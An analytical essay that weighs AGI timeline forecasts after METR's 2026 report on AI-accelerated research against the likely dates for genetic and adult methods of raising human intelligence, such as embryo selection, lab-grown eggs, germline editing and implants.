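If AI has doubled the rate of progress, Cotra explains, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Progress also uses up the easier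 discoveries, so Cotra puts the speedup needed by now at about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The authors published the new dates with a call for a pause.

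They estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, then used several methods to project when it could take over research:

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI automates keeps growing | Late 2027 |
| The speedup that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
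| The full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

This agreement counts for less because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The February 2027 date also assumes that METR's estimate is right, since it uses only the simulations that match that estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November. The authors took the surprise as a sign that their model was wrong, but it could also mean that METR's estimate is too high.

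Other close observers moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warned that some people were overreacting. He reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

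In 2018 Kokotajlo thought AGI would arrive around 2070, which is close to the claim about the 2060s. By the time he and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, he thought 2027 was the most likely year. His dates then moved later, and at the start of 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, because time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed and a new model had impressed him. By August his median was November 2027.

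A forecaster who has moved his date by four decades could move it again, so his current date deserves some caution, but others can check his record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Progress was slower than predicted, but not nearly slow enough to support a date in the 2060s.

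### The case for later dates

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether this would lead to AI that can do all other cognitive work. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI will get very good at coding and running experiments, but think it will still lack the data to master work outside AI research, where success is harder to define and measure. The report gives them no reason to abandon that view.

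The usual reply is that a superhuman AI researcher could solve this problem too, by finding ways to learn from less data or from simulations. Mowshowitz expects such a system to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else. This is plausible for work that resembles research, but much less certain for work with slow feedback. For example, a company may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good, however fast its AI can think.

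Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more computing power. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Greenblatt.

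Tadepalli also thinks the speedups that staff report are too high. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98 percent of its researchers rather than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40 percent. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3x for each researcher, and only about 1.1x for overall progress. But the question compared new AI with older AI, so the answers leave out whatever the older model contributed, and they come from a different company than the staff reports.

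This is a good argument against treating 2027 as the most likely date, but a much weaker one for a date in the 2060s. Without the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, the best estimate would return to roughly the August 2026 forecasts, whose median dates for automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030.

Naam's main argument is against the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each advance is harder to find than the last, and that even steady progress takes exponentially more resources.

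In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain led to another half as large. More generally, if each gain is *g* times as large as the last, and *g* is less than 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *g*) times the first one. If Naam is right that feedback has to be five to ten times stronger to reach the threshold of 1, *g* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds 11 to 25 percent to progress from other sources. The 1.7x speedup that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report would put *g* at about 0.4, which is higher than Naam's estimate but still too low for a runaway process. The value could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

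Even if Naam is right, AGI could arrive soon, because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Progress only has to continue long enough, and Naam expects it to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

In his *FAQ* on AGI and reprogenetics, Benson-Tilsen raises a more basic doubt. He argues that today's AI has mostly copied its skills from huge amounts of human writing and other data, so it is good at things people have left many examples of. People still learn from far fewer examples and are better at coming up with useful new concepts. On this view, rapid improvement shows how much there was to copy and is little evidence of how close AI is to thinking for itself. He also expects AI to help little with the most important research, because slow coding was never what held that research back.

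The AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 counts against a strong version of this argument, since nobody had written down a solution to copy. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that reinforcement learning and speed explain some of AI's progress. Evidence on research judgment is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which one of Anthropic's models matched human experts at judging research ideas, on tasks with verifiable answers, but METR's staff found no use for any of the AI-designed evaluations. The difference fits Benson-Tilsen's view fairly well, though models have often closed similar gaps within a year or two.

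### What AGI in the 2060s would require

These models would need large changes to give a date in the 2060s. Even if AGI needs a time horizon of a hundred working years, doubling of METR's horizon would have to slow from every 3.6 months to about every three years for AI to reach that length in 2066. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, doubling of the speedup in coding would have to slow from every five months to about every nine years. For AGI to arrive that late, current trends would have to almost stop, or AI would have to keep improving on these measures without becoming able to do everything else.

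Several kinds of barrier could have that effect:

- **A missing idea.** Current methods never produce the ability to learn quickly and form new concepts, and neither people nor AI systems find a method that does for about 40 years.
- **Slow feedback.** AI masters mathematics, coding and AI research but can learn much other work only from results that take years to arrive.
- **Shortage of resources.** Computing power and investment stop growing before AI is good enough, and better algorithms don't make up the difference.

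None of these is absurd, but each would have to last for decades while a large industry and increasingly capable AI tried to get past it. Tadepalli, Naam and Benson-Tilsen don't argue that any of them will last that long. Tadepalli argues against a 2027 date for AGI, Naam against an intelligence explosion, and Benson-Tilsen against being more than about 80 percent sure of AGI within 15 years. Someone could accept all three arguments and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

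A median in the 2060s requires high confidence that there is a barrier of this kind. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive before 2066 unless there is such a barrier, and that a barrier would have a 60 percent chance of lasting until then. For the median to be 2066, the chance of a barrier has to be 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent. If a barrier would have only a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, the forecaster has to be certain that one exists. A forecaster who thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a barrier, and a 60 percent chance that it would last, should give a 15 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2066.

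A figure of that size is compatible with Lifland's August forecast, which gave a 10 percent chance that even coding would not be automated by October 2070. It is well below the 40 percent chance that the expert panel implied for AGI arriving after 2065. The panel's figure is probably too high, because the panel answered months before METR's report. But the trend forecasters may give too little weight to barriers that can't be seen in their data.

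People could also delay AGI on purpose, but since August the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

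## How human intelligence could be raised

People could raise human intelligence by choosing or changing a child's genes before birth, or by altering the brains of adults. Some parents already use embryo selection, but it adds only a few IQ points. Stronger genetic methods mostly depend on turning laboratory-grown cells into eggs, sperm or embryos that can become healthy children, which nobody has done in humans. Doctors have restored lost abilities such as hearing in adults, but no drug, implant or transplant has given healthy people a large, lasting rise in general intelligence.

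### Embryo selection

To predict the traits of a couple's IVF embryos, a laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. A child chosen by this score has a better-than-average combination of the parents' genes, with no new ones added.

Researchers build the scores from studies that compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on intelligence tests. They measure a score's accuracy by R², the share of the variance in test results that it explains. The expected gain in IQ from choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, instead of one at random, is roughly:

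expected gain ≈ (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, so 15 × √R² is the standard deviation of predicted IQ across the population. The formula divides R² by two because only about half of the genetic variance lies within families, so embryos from one couple vary less than unrelated people do. The first term is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos typically exceeds the average one.

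For ten embryos, the first term is about 1.54. If the score explains a tenth of the variance, the rest of the formula is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. The expected gain is their product, about 5 points, which would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

This is an average, and any one family could do much better or worse. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, two siblings differ by about 12 points on average. One of the embryos the parents passed over could easily have become a more able child than the one they chose.

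Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, so choosing from a hundred embryos would add only about 8 points. Improving the scores also has a limited effect, because the gain rises with the square root of R², the share of IQ variance a score captures. Benson-Tilsen estimates that genes explain more than 70 percent of IQ differences. Even a score that captured 70 percent of the variance would add less than 14 points with ten embryos. He defines strong augmentation as a gain of more than 37 points, so choosing among one couple's ordinary IVF embryos can't produce it, however good the scores become.

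### How well the scores predict

The best public scores still explain much less than that. *Polygenic scores* built on a study of about 270,000 people predict about 5 percent of the variance in adult intelligence, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. More recent scores predict up to 11 percent of the variance in cognitive abilities, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*. With ten embryos, the formula gives gains of 3.6 points at 5 percent and 5.4 points at 11 percent.

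Both percentages come from comparing unrelated people, and they exaggerate what a score can do for embryos. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* says most studies make this kind of comparison. Parents with high scores tend to have more education and money, and their children benefit from growing up with both. A score picks up some of that advantage along with the direct effect of the genes. But a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only the direct effect can make one more able than another. In the sibling study, differences in socioeconomic status accounted for most of the effects between families.

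*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the industry, notes that polygenic scores for most traits predict about as well within families as between them, but cognitive and behavioural scores are often much less accurate within families. It adds that when people choose partners similar to themselves, their embryos may also differ less from each other, leaving less variation to select from.

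The corrected gain is the formula's gain multiplied by the ratio of the score's effect between siblings to its effect between unrelated people. If the effect is half as large between siblings, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 2.6.

The most accurate score with a published test between siblings is commercial, and it loses less of its effect than that. In 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, a large British health database, it explained 16.4 percent of the variance in a short reasoning test, and it kept 88 percent of its effect when its developers compared siblings with each other. In an American sample of 736 pairs aged nine and ten, it kept 96 percent.

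The reasoning test has only 13 questions, and people who retake it often get a different result. This noise makes the genetic score look less accurate than it is at predicting underlying ability. After correcting for the noise, the developers estimate that the score's correlation with ability is about 0.45 within families. Using 0.45 in place of √R² gives an expected gain of 7.3 points from ten embryos.

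That figure is uncertain, partly because the developers keep their method secret and outsiders can't check how accurate the score is. One of three reviewers recommended that the journal reject the results unless the developers disclosed the method. The score also works less well for people whose ancestors weren't European. Its effect was 66 percent as large among African Americans as among European Americans, and 59 percent as large among East Asian Americans, although the East Asian sample had only 136 people. At those rates, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would be between 4 and 5 points.

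These results fall well short of an influential early estimate. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Their simulation assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which gives 11.5 points from ten. To get that spread from the formula, a score has to explain 50 percent of the variance with no loss between siblings, about three times what the commercial score explains. The following gains come from putting each set of assumptions into the formula:

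| Number of embryos | R² of 0.10, no loss between siblings | R² of 0.10, half the effect lost | Commercial score, corrected for test noise | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Others have reached similar figures. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016 and 2017, put the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos at 9 IQ points, on the basis that common variants explain a third of the variance. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by a founder of a gene-editing company, estimates gains of 2 points with two embryos, 6 with ten and 10.5 with a hundred. Its author argues for editing because the gains from selection level off so quickly.

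### Eggs and sperm from ordinary cells

Few couples get close to a hundred embryos, because doctors can collect only a limited number of eggs. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) would remove that limit. Researchers turn skin or blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become any kind of cell in the body. They then guide the stem cells through the stages by which an embryo's cells become eggs or sperm. The hardest stages include meiosis, the division that shuffles the chromosomes inherited from each parent and leaves each egg or sperm with half the usual number.

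IVG works in mice. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into eggs in 2016. The eggs produced healthy pups that lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own. Scientific American's *Mice with Two Fathers* reports that Hayashi's team later made eggs from the cells of male mice and used them to produce pups with two fathers.

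Researchers haven't got as far with human cells. Conception, a company that wants to make eggs for infertile people, announced in June 2026 that it had made early human eggs from blood cells. The eggs grew inside miniature ovaries that also came from stem cells. The company still has to grow the eggs to maturity before anyone can fertilise them.

Sperm research has reached a similar point. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) describes how University of Pennsylvania researchers made early-stage sperm cells from human skin or blood cells. They combined the human cells with supporting cells from mouse testes, then transplanted the mixture into live mice. Some of the cells began meiosis, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, but none could mature fully.

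According to a Chinese news report, *实验室培养精子* (文, 2026), six months after the transplant most of the human cells had stopped developing at an immature stage, and monkey cells stopped there too. The lead researcher, Kotaro Sasaki, suspects that mouse tissue can't fully support human cells, and Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles, thinks human supporting cells would help. Commercial interest has outpaced such results. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses claims that people have already made human sperm in the laboratory.

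Two other groups have worked on meiosis directly. George Church's laboratory at Harvard switched on the genes that control it, and the cells got about two-thirds of the way through, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* reports a different method from September 2025. Researchers replaced a human egg's chromosomes with those of a skin cell, then made the egg expel half of them. Some of these eggs formed early embryos after fertilisation. In Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised*, Roger Sturmey, a professor of reproductive medicine, called the work important but said success rates were comparatively low. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it would be more useful to infertile people than to anyone who wanted hundreds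 of embryos.

A lab-grown egg that looks mature might still have the wrong chemical marks on its DNA. Eggs and sperm carry these marks, which control which genes are active in the embryo, and the mother's marks differ from the father's. A cell with perfect DNA but the wrong marks may fail to develop or produce an unhealthy child. Benson-Tilsen calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck for the genetic routes. Researchers don't yet fully understand which marks healthy development needs, or how to give them to a lab-grown cell.

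Even if IVG worked safely, using it once would add little. With a score that explains 10 percent of the variance, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos would gain about 11 IQ points. Larger gains would come from using IVG more than once.

### Repeated selection and chromosome selection

Cattle breeders can produce larger animals by selecting in every generation, and the gains add up. With IVG, a laboratory could do the same with human cells without waiting for each generation to grow up. It would make a batch of embryos, pick the one with the highest score, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, cross them with those from another selected embryo, and repeat. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described the idea in its current form in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom expected it could allow very large changes if IVG succeeded in humans.

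At 5.2 points per round, a laboratory would need seven to eight rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos to gain 37.5 points. If the score loses half its effect between siblings, the laboratory would need about 15 rounds. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. Shuffling the chromosomes also gradually separates the variants in the score from the variants that affect the brain. Errors in the chemical marks could also build up from round to round.

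Benson-Tilsen favours a version that doesn't use embryos. Researchers would make cells go through meiosis in a dish, read the DNA of the resulting cells, and combine the best ones for another round. He estimates very roughly that this could raise a genome's score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for about $100,000. A score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of about a third with IQ, so he converts ten standard deviations of score into 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points.

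The arithmetic is right, but it uses the correlation among unrelated people. If the score loses half its effect within families, the same procedure gives 25 points. With the commercial score's correlation of 0.45, it would give 67. More seriously, a score may not predict anything so far from the average. Almost everyone in the studies is within four standard deviations of the mean, and probably nobody has ever been ten above it.

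Chromosome selection would be more direct. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes and pass on one from each pair, more or less at random. Picking the better chromosome from every pair in both parents would mean making 46 small selections instead of one large one.

If each chromosome contributes equally to the score and passes to the child whole, each of the 46 has a standard deviation of 1/√46 of the whole score's. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the better of two for every chromosome raises the score by 0.56 × √46, or about 3.8 standard deviations. With an R² of 0.10, that is about 18 IQ points, compared with 5 for choosing among ten embryos. The gain would be 9 points if half of the effect disappears within families, and 26 with the commercial score. Taking chromosomes from more than two people would raise it further.

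To do this, a laboratory would have to identify chromosomes in living cells and move them without damaging them. But the method might avoid the hardest part of IVG, which is recreating the right chemical marks on the chromosomes. Benson-Tilsen points out that chromosomes taken from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs already carry these marks.

### Germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA itself, so it isn't limited to variants that the parents have. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the cut. Newer tools called base editors replace a single letter and damage only one strand.

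Human embryos are bad at repairing cuts through both strands of DNA. *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks*, a study of embryos treated with CRISPR, found that chromosomes were often left unrepaired or repaired wrongly. Embryos cope much better with damage to one strand, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), which is why several groups have moved to base editing.

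Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University published the most careful test so far of base editing in human embryos in September 2026. The team edited genes for cholesterol and blood proteins in single-cell embryos and followed the embryos for about a week. Columbia's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that in some experiments every cell carried the intended edit and the embryos appeared to develop normally. But base editing also caused some large deletions, made unintended changes near the target and elsewhere, and left some embryos with different changes in different cells. High levels of some editors stopped development. Egli concluded that the method was not yet safe for clinical use.

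These problems took time to emerge. An earlier version of the paper, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, came out in June and reported no large deletions. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* noted that most of the embryos in that version were mosaics, with cells that differed genetically. The bioethicists Dawson and Ross warned in The Hastings Center's *Off Target* that the team hadn't used the most sensitive method available for finding unintended edits.

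Another group got similarly mixed results when it used base editing to study a gene called NANOG. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, 39 of 46 samples from 12 embryos carried the intended change, but only 17 had it in both copies of the gene throughout the sample. In 10 of the 12 embryos, the editor had also changed a DNA letter three places away.

All of these experiments targeted one to three genes, whereas intelligence depends on thousands. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) models how editing up to ten variants at once could change the risk of common diseases. In the model, lifetime risk falls from 10 percent to 0.2 percent for type 2 diabetes, from 6 percent to 0.1 percent for coronary artery disease, and from 5 percent to under 0.6 percent for Alzheimer's. The reductions are this large partly because some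 protective variants are rare and have large effects. Depression has fewer such variants, and its risk falls only from 15 percent to 9 percent.

Visscher and colleagues didn't model intelligence, though they thought it conceivable that editing could one day change it on a large scale. That would take far more edits. *How to Make Superbabies* claims that 500 edits chosen with current data would add about 50 IQ points, an average of 0.1 each. The essay puts the present limit in a fertilised egg at perhaps five edits. Five average edits would add half a point. Choosing those with the largest effects would add more, but the gain would still be tiny.

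Small error rates also matter much more when there are many edits. If each edit has a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage, the chance of avoiding any serious damage is 95 percent with five edits but only 5 percent with 300. If the risk per edit fell to 0.1 percent, the chance with 300 edits would be 74 percent.

The usual proposal is to edit stem cells rather than embryos. A laboratory could make a few edits, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat. Turning the finished cell into a baby is difficult because embryonic stem cells soon lose the ability to form a complete organism when grown in a dish. *How to Make Superbabies* proposes a solution based on a 2023 paper by Sergiy Velychko and collaborators, who changed one building block of a protein used to make stem cells and got cells with much greater developmental potential. According to the essay,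 this could make large-scale editing possible if it works well enough in primates. Stem cell editing faces much the same bottleneck as IVG.

Unlike selection, editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. Most of the variants in a polygenic score are markers, which predict intelligence because they lie close to a variant that affects it and children usually inherit the two together. A marker is good enough for choosing an embryo, but changing the marker alone would not raise intelligence. According to Visscher and colleagues, researchers have identified very few causal variants with certainty, even for common diseases.

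For a trait like blood pressure, editing the wrong variants reduces the benefit proportionally. If two of ten edits expected to have equal effects do nothing, a fifth of the gain is lost. The loss can be larger for disease. For coronary artery disease, misidentifying the two most important variants cuts the predicted reduction in risk from 32-fold to under 10-fold.

Visscher and colleagues think it may become technically possible in about 30 years to edit tens or hundreds of variants, but they say it is highly uncertain whether this would be practical. A reply in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), objects that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. The two sides mostly agree about what is possible today, but disagree about whether a model that assumes the technical problems are solved is a useful guide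 to what editing could achieve.

### Side effects of large genetic changes

Even if researchers solved these problems and could write any genome, large changes might still do harm, because many genes affect more than one trait. A variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. Visscher and colleagues also modelled traits for which evolution favours the middle of the range. They found that large changes in such traits could make people substantially less healthy and fertile, and they warn that some heavily edited embryos might not survive.

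Benson-Tilsen discusses a general form of this worry known as Algernon's law. If a simple change could make people more intelligent without any drawback, it should have evolved already, so a simple change that hasn't evolved probably has a drawback. He sees several ways around this. Evolution removes mildly harmful mutations slowly, so many remain that a laboratory could remove. Some old drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more food, no longer matter. And people may accept trade-offs that natural selection works against, such as having fewer children in return for greater ability.

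The evidence from people alive today is reassuring but limited. The developers of the commercial score tested it for links with 20 psychological traits in American children. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and the score had no significant link with autistic traits after correction for multiple tests. But most comparisons were between unrelated children, so family circumstances may explain part of the pattern. The comparisons also cover only the natural range of scores.

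Animal breeders have pushed traits far beyond their natural range. *How to Make Superbabies* says that modern chickens weigh about 40 standard deviations more than their wild ancestors, mostly through new combinations of old variants. This is good evidence that large genetic changes are possible, but broiler chickens are unhealthy. The essay attributes this to breeders selecting for productivity and not health, and says the first generation of enhanced people should stay close to the limits of natural human variation. Visscher and colleagues similarly mention restricting changes to combinations of protective variants that some people already have. Either rule would lower the risk but also rule out the most extreme gains.

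### Drugs, implants and transplants in adults

Adults could benefit from augmentation without waiting for a child to grow up, and they can consent to it. But most successes so far have repaired damage or made up for a lost function, and the same methods may not improve a healthy brain.

A stimulant can help a tired person concentrate, which may improve their work without raising the best they could do when rested. Benson-Tilsen similarly describes magnetic stimulation of the brain as "counting up from negative up to zero". He dismisses drugs, brain training and diet as far too weak. A more ambitious idea is to find signalling molecules that would restore childhood learning abilities in adults. He says he hasn't studied it enough to know whether it makes sense, and those abilities may depend on connections that the adult brain has lost.

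Gene editing is also used in adults. British and American regulators have approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, in which doctors edit a patient's blood-forming cells outside the body. Brain cells would have to be edited inside the body, so doctors would need to deliver editors to billions of cells through the brain's protective barriers, and each dose would risk damaging DNA. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing, so changing them later may achieve little. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate of the gain is two or three standard deviations. That would be a very large effect, but it is a guess about a treatment that nobody has tried.

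Brain implants have produced the most striking results in patients. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, and electrodes in the brain let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech by thinking. These devices carry information into or out of the brain but don't change how well people reason. A direct link to a computer might save a healthy person some typing, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would add much creative ability, because nobody knows how to write software that does anything useful with the brain signals involved in thinking.

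He sees more promise in connecting parts of the brain to each other. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between regions matters for intelligence. Electronic links could add to that communication. But he estimates that a major effect would need over a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Each tenfold increase might take several years, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many connections, though he isn't sure the pair would be any better at solving hard problems.

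Surgeons could also add brain cells. They have transplanted cells into people with Parkinson's disease to replace some of those the disease destroys. Benson-Tilsen imagines adding more than 100 million neurons to a healthy brain. That would increase the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons by only about 0.1 percent, so the benefit would depend on where the new cells went and how well they connected. Lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue have connected with the brains of mice. Nobody knows whether extra cells would make a healthy person more intelligent, and finding out would expose people to the large risks of brain surgery.

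### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain by scanning it in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. Researchers could then speed up the simulation, copy it, or test changes and undo those that failed. The emulation could also keep growing, because no skull would limit its size.

Brain emulation is probably the hardest of these routes. Scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron in under a second, but Benson-Tilsen says little is known about the processes that take more than about five seconds, which learning and extended thought depend on. Fully testing whether an emulation worked would also be extremely expensive. If the emulation thought badly, researchers would have trouble telling whether the scan, the model of the neurons or the software was at fault.

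He also considers it much more dangerous than other kinds of augmentation. A partial success could give AI developers a major advance towards AGI without producing a faithful copy of anyone. The parts of the brain most involved in motivation vary more in structure than the cortex does, so researchers might reproduce reasoning correctly before they could do the same for values. The result could be a mind with human-like abilities but altered or alien goals.

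### The dispute over adult routes

People who fear that AGI will arrive soon often prefer adult methods to genetic ones because adult methods could help sooner. In his *FAQ* on AGI and genetic augmentation, Benson-Tilsen accepts that logic but doubts that adult methods would be quicker, mainly because researchers have less data to work from. Billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, and researchers can see how those people turned out. No such natural experiment exists for brain implants or cell transplants, and a year-long test on one volunteer yields data about only that person.

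Progress on methods for adults would also be hard to measure. Volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice, and a real improvement might take years to appear as they learned to use their new abilities. Researchers can use animal experiments to check whether a treatment is safe, but they can't learn much about human reasoning from any measure of animal intelligence. They might need many rounds of experiments, each lasting months or years, because nobody knows which treatment to start with. Researchers working on the genetic routes know roughly which genes they want, and they can do most of the remaining work on cells and animals.

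He adds that children's brains are easier to change because a growing brain can compensate for small disturbances, while an adult brain has lost much of its flexibility. But he says he would probably join a project to augment adults if it had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, enough to try several methods at once.

Supporters of raising intelligence in adults expect AI to decipher the networks that control how neurons grow and connect, and to find a few master switches with large effects. They also expect adult methods to face fewer legal and ethical obstacles. Some point to studies of brain tissue from surgical patients, in which the length and branching of neurons explained about a quarter of the variation in the patients' IQs. They reason that a drug that made neurons branch more might raise intelligence.

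That finding suggests where to look, but it doesn't show that such a drug would work. Neurons may branch more in people who think more, or something earlier in development may cause both. Extra growth in the wrong place could also cause seizures or cancer. Even supporters admit that, except for gene editing, they can't reliably estimate how many IQ points any of these methods would add.

Benson-Tilsen's argument about data is the stronger one, at least for modest gains. His claim that the genetic routes probably don't need a full test in people is much weaker. Data from existing people can show which variants go with higher intelligence within the natural range, but not what happens when one person has hundreds more of them than anyone before. They also can't show whether a child from a laboratory-made egg will stay healthy for life. A child harmed by genome edits can't undo them the way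 an adult can stop taking a drug, and some effects might not appear for decades.

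## When augmentation could arrive, and whether AGI comes first

If the genetic methods work, the first strongly augmented people will probably reach adulthood in the 2060s or 2070s. That fits the claim's date for augmentation, but most AGI forecasts are earlier, so AGI will probably come first. There is much less evidence about augmentation than about AGI, and nobody has made a careful forecast of when strong augmentation will arrive.

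### Building a date from its parts

A date for genetic augmentation has three parts: the years until a method works and doctors judge it safe, the years until enough parents use it to make a difference, and the 20 to 25 years that the children need to grow up and train. If the first safe use is in 2040 and the children need 25 years, they start serious work in 2065. Changing the parts moves the date by decades:

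| What happens | First safe use | Years until many use it | Years to grow up | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as fast as possible | 2029 | 0 | 20 | 2049 |
| Basic example | 2040 | 0 | 25 | 2065 |
| Parents adopt the method slowly | 2040 | 10 | 25 | 2075 |
| The biology takes ten years longer | 2050 | 0 | 25 | 2075 |
| Regulators wait for the first children to grow up | 2055 | 10 | 25 | 2090 |

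For augmentation to arrive in the 2040s, strongly augmented babies would have to be born by 2029, which is close to impossible because nobody has yet made a mature human egg from a stem cell. Only a method that works in adults could plausibly arrive that soon, because it wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up. Augmentation would never arrive if laboratories can't get the chemical marks on the DNA right, if large genetic changes do too much harm, or if governments ban the work and the ban holds.

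Adding up a best guess for each stage tends to give too early a date, because a stage can take far longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. Suppose development and adoption could each take 5, 10 or 30 years, with equal chances. The two medians of 10 years add up to 20, but five of the nine possible combinations take 35 years or more, so the median total is 35 years.

Safety is the hardest part to quantify. *Biointelligence explosion*, an essay on biological enhancement, says that long-term randomised trials would take decades. A critic in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* makes the same point about side effects. If regulators insist on waiting until the first children reach adulthood, the time it takes to grow up counts twice, as in the last row of the table.

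Doctors don't always wait that long, but even simple fertility products take years to test. Gameto grows ovarian cells from stem cells and uses them to help a woman's own eggs mature outside the body. That is far easier than making an egg from a blood cell, and at least one healthy patient has had a baby this way. Yet the Wyss Institute's *Human ovarian organoids to improve women's health* shows that in 2025 Gameto was still recruiting for a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. At that pace, 2040 is an optimistic date for the first safe use of a method that combines lab-grown eggs with many rounds of selection.

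A strong augmentation method could greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs even if few parents used it. The Aquila Report's *In 20 to 40 years most Americans won't have sex to reproduce* puts births from IVF and artificial insemination at about 100,000 a year in the United States, or 2.5 percent of the total. If a method added an average of 50 IQ points to that many children a year, and their scores were spread as widely as other people's, about 25,000 of them would have an IQ of 160 or more. On a normal curve, only about 4,000 of the world's roughly 130 million babies a year would reach that level without augmentation.

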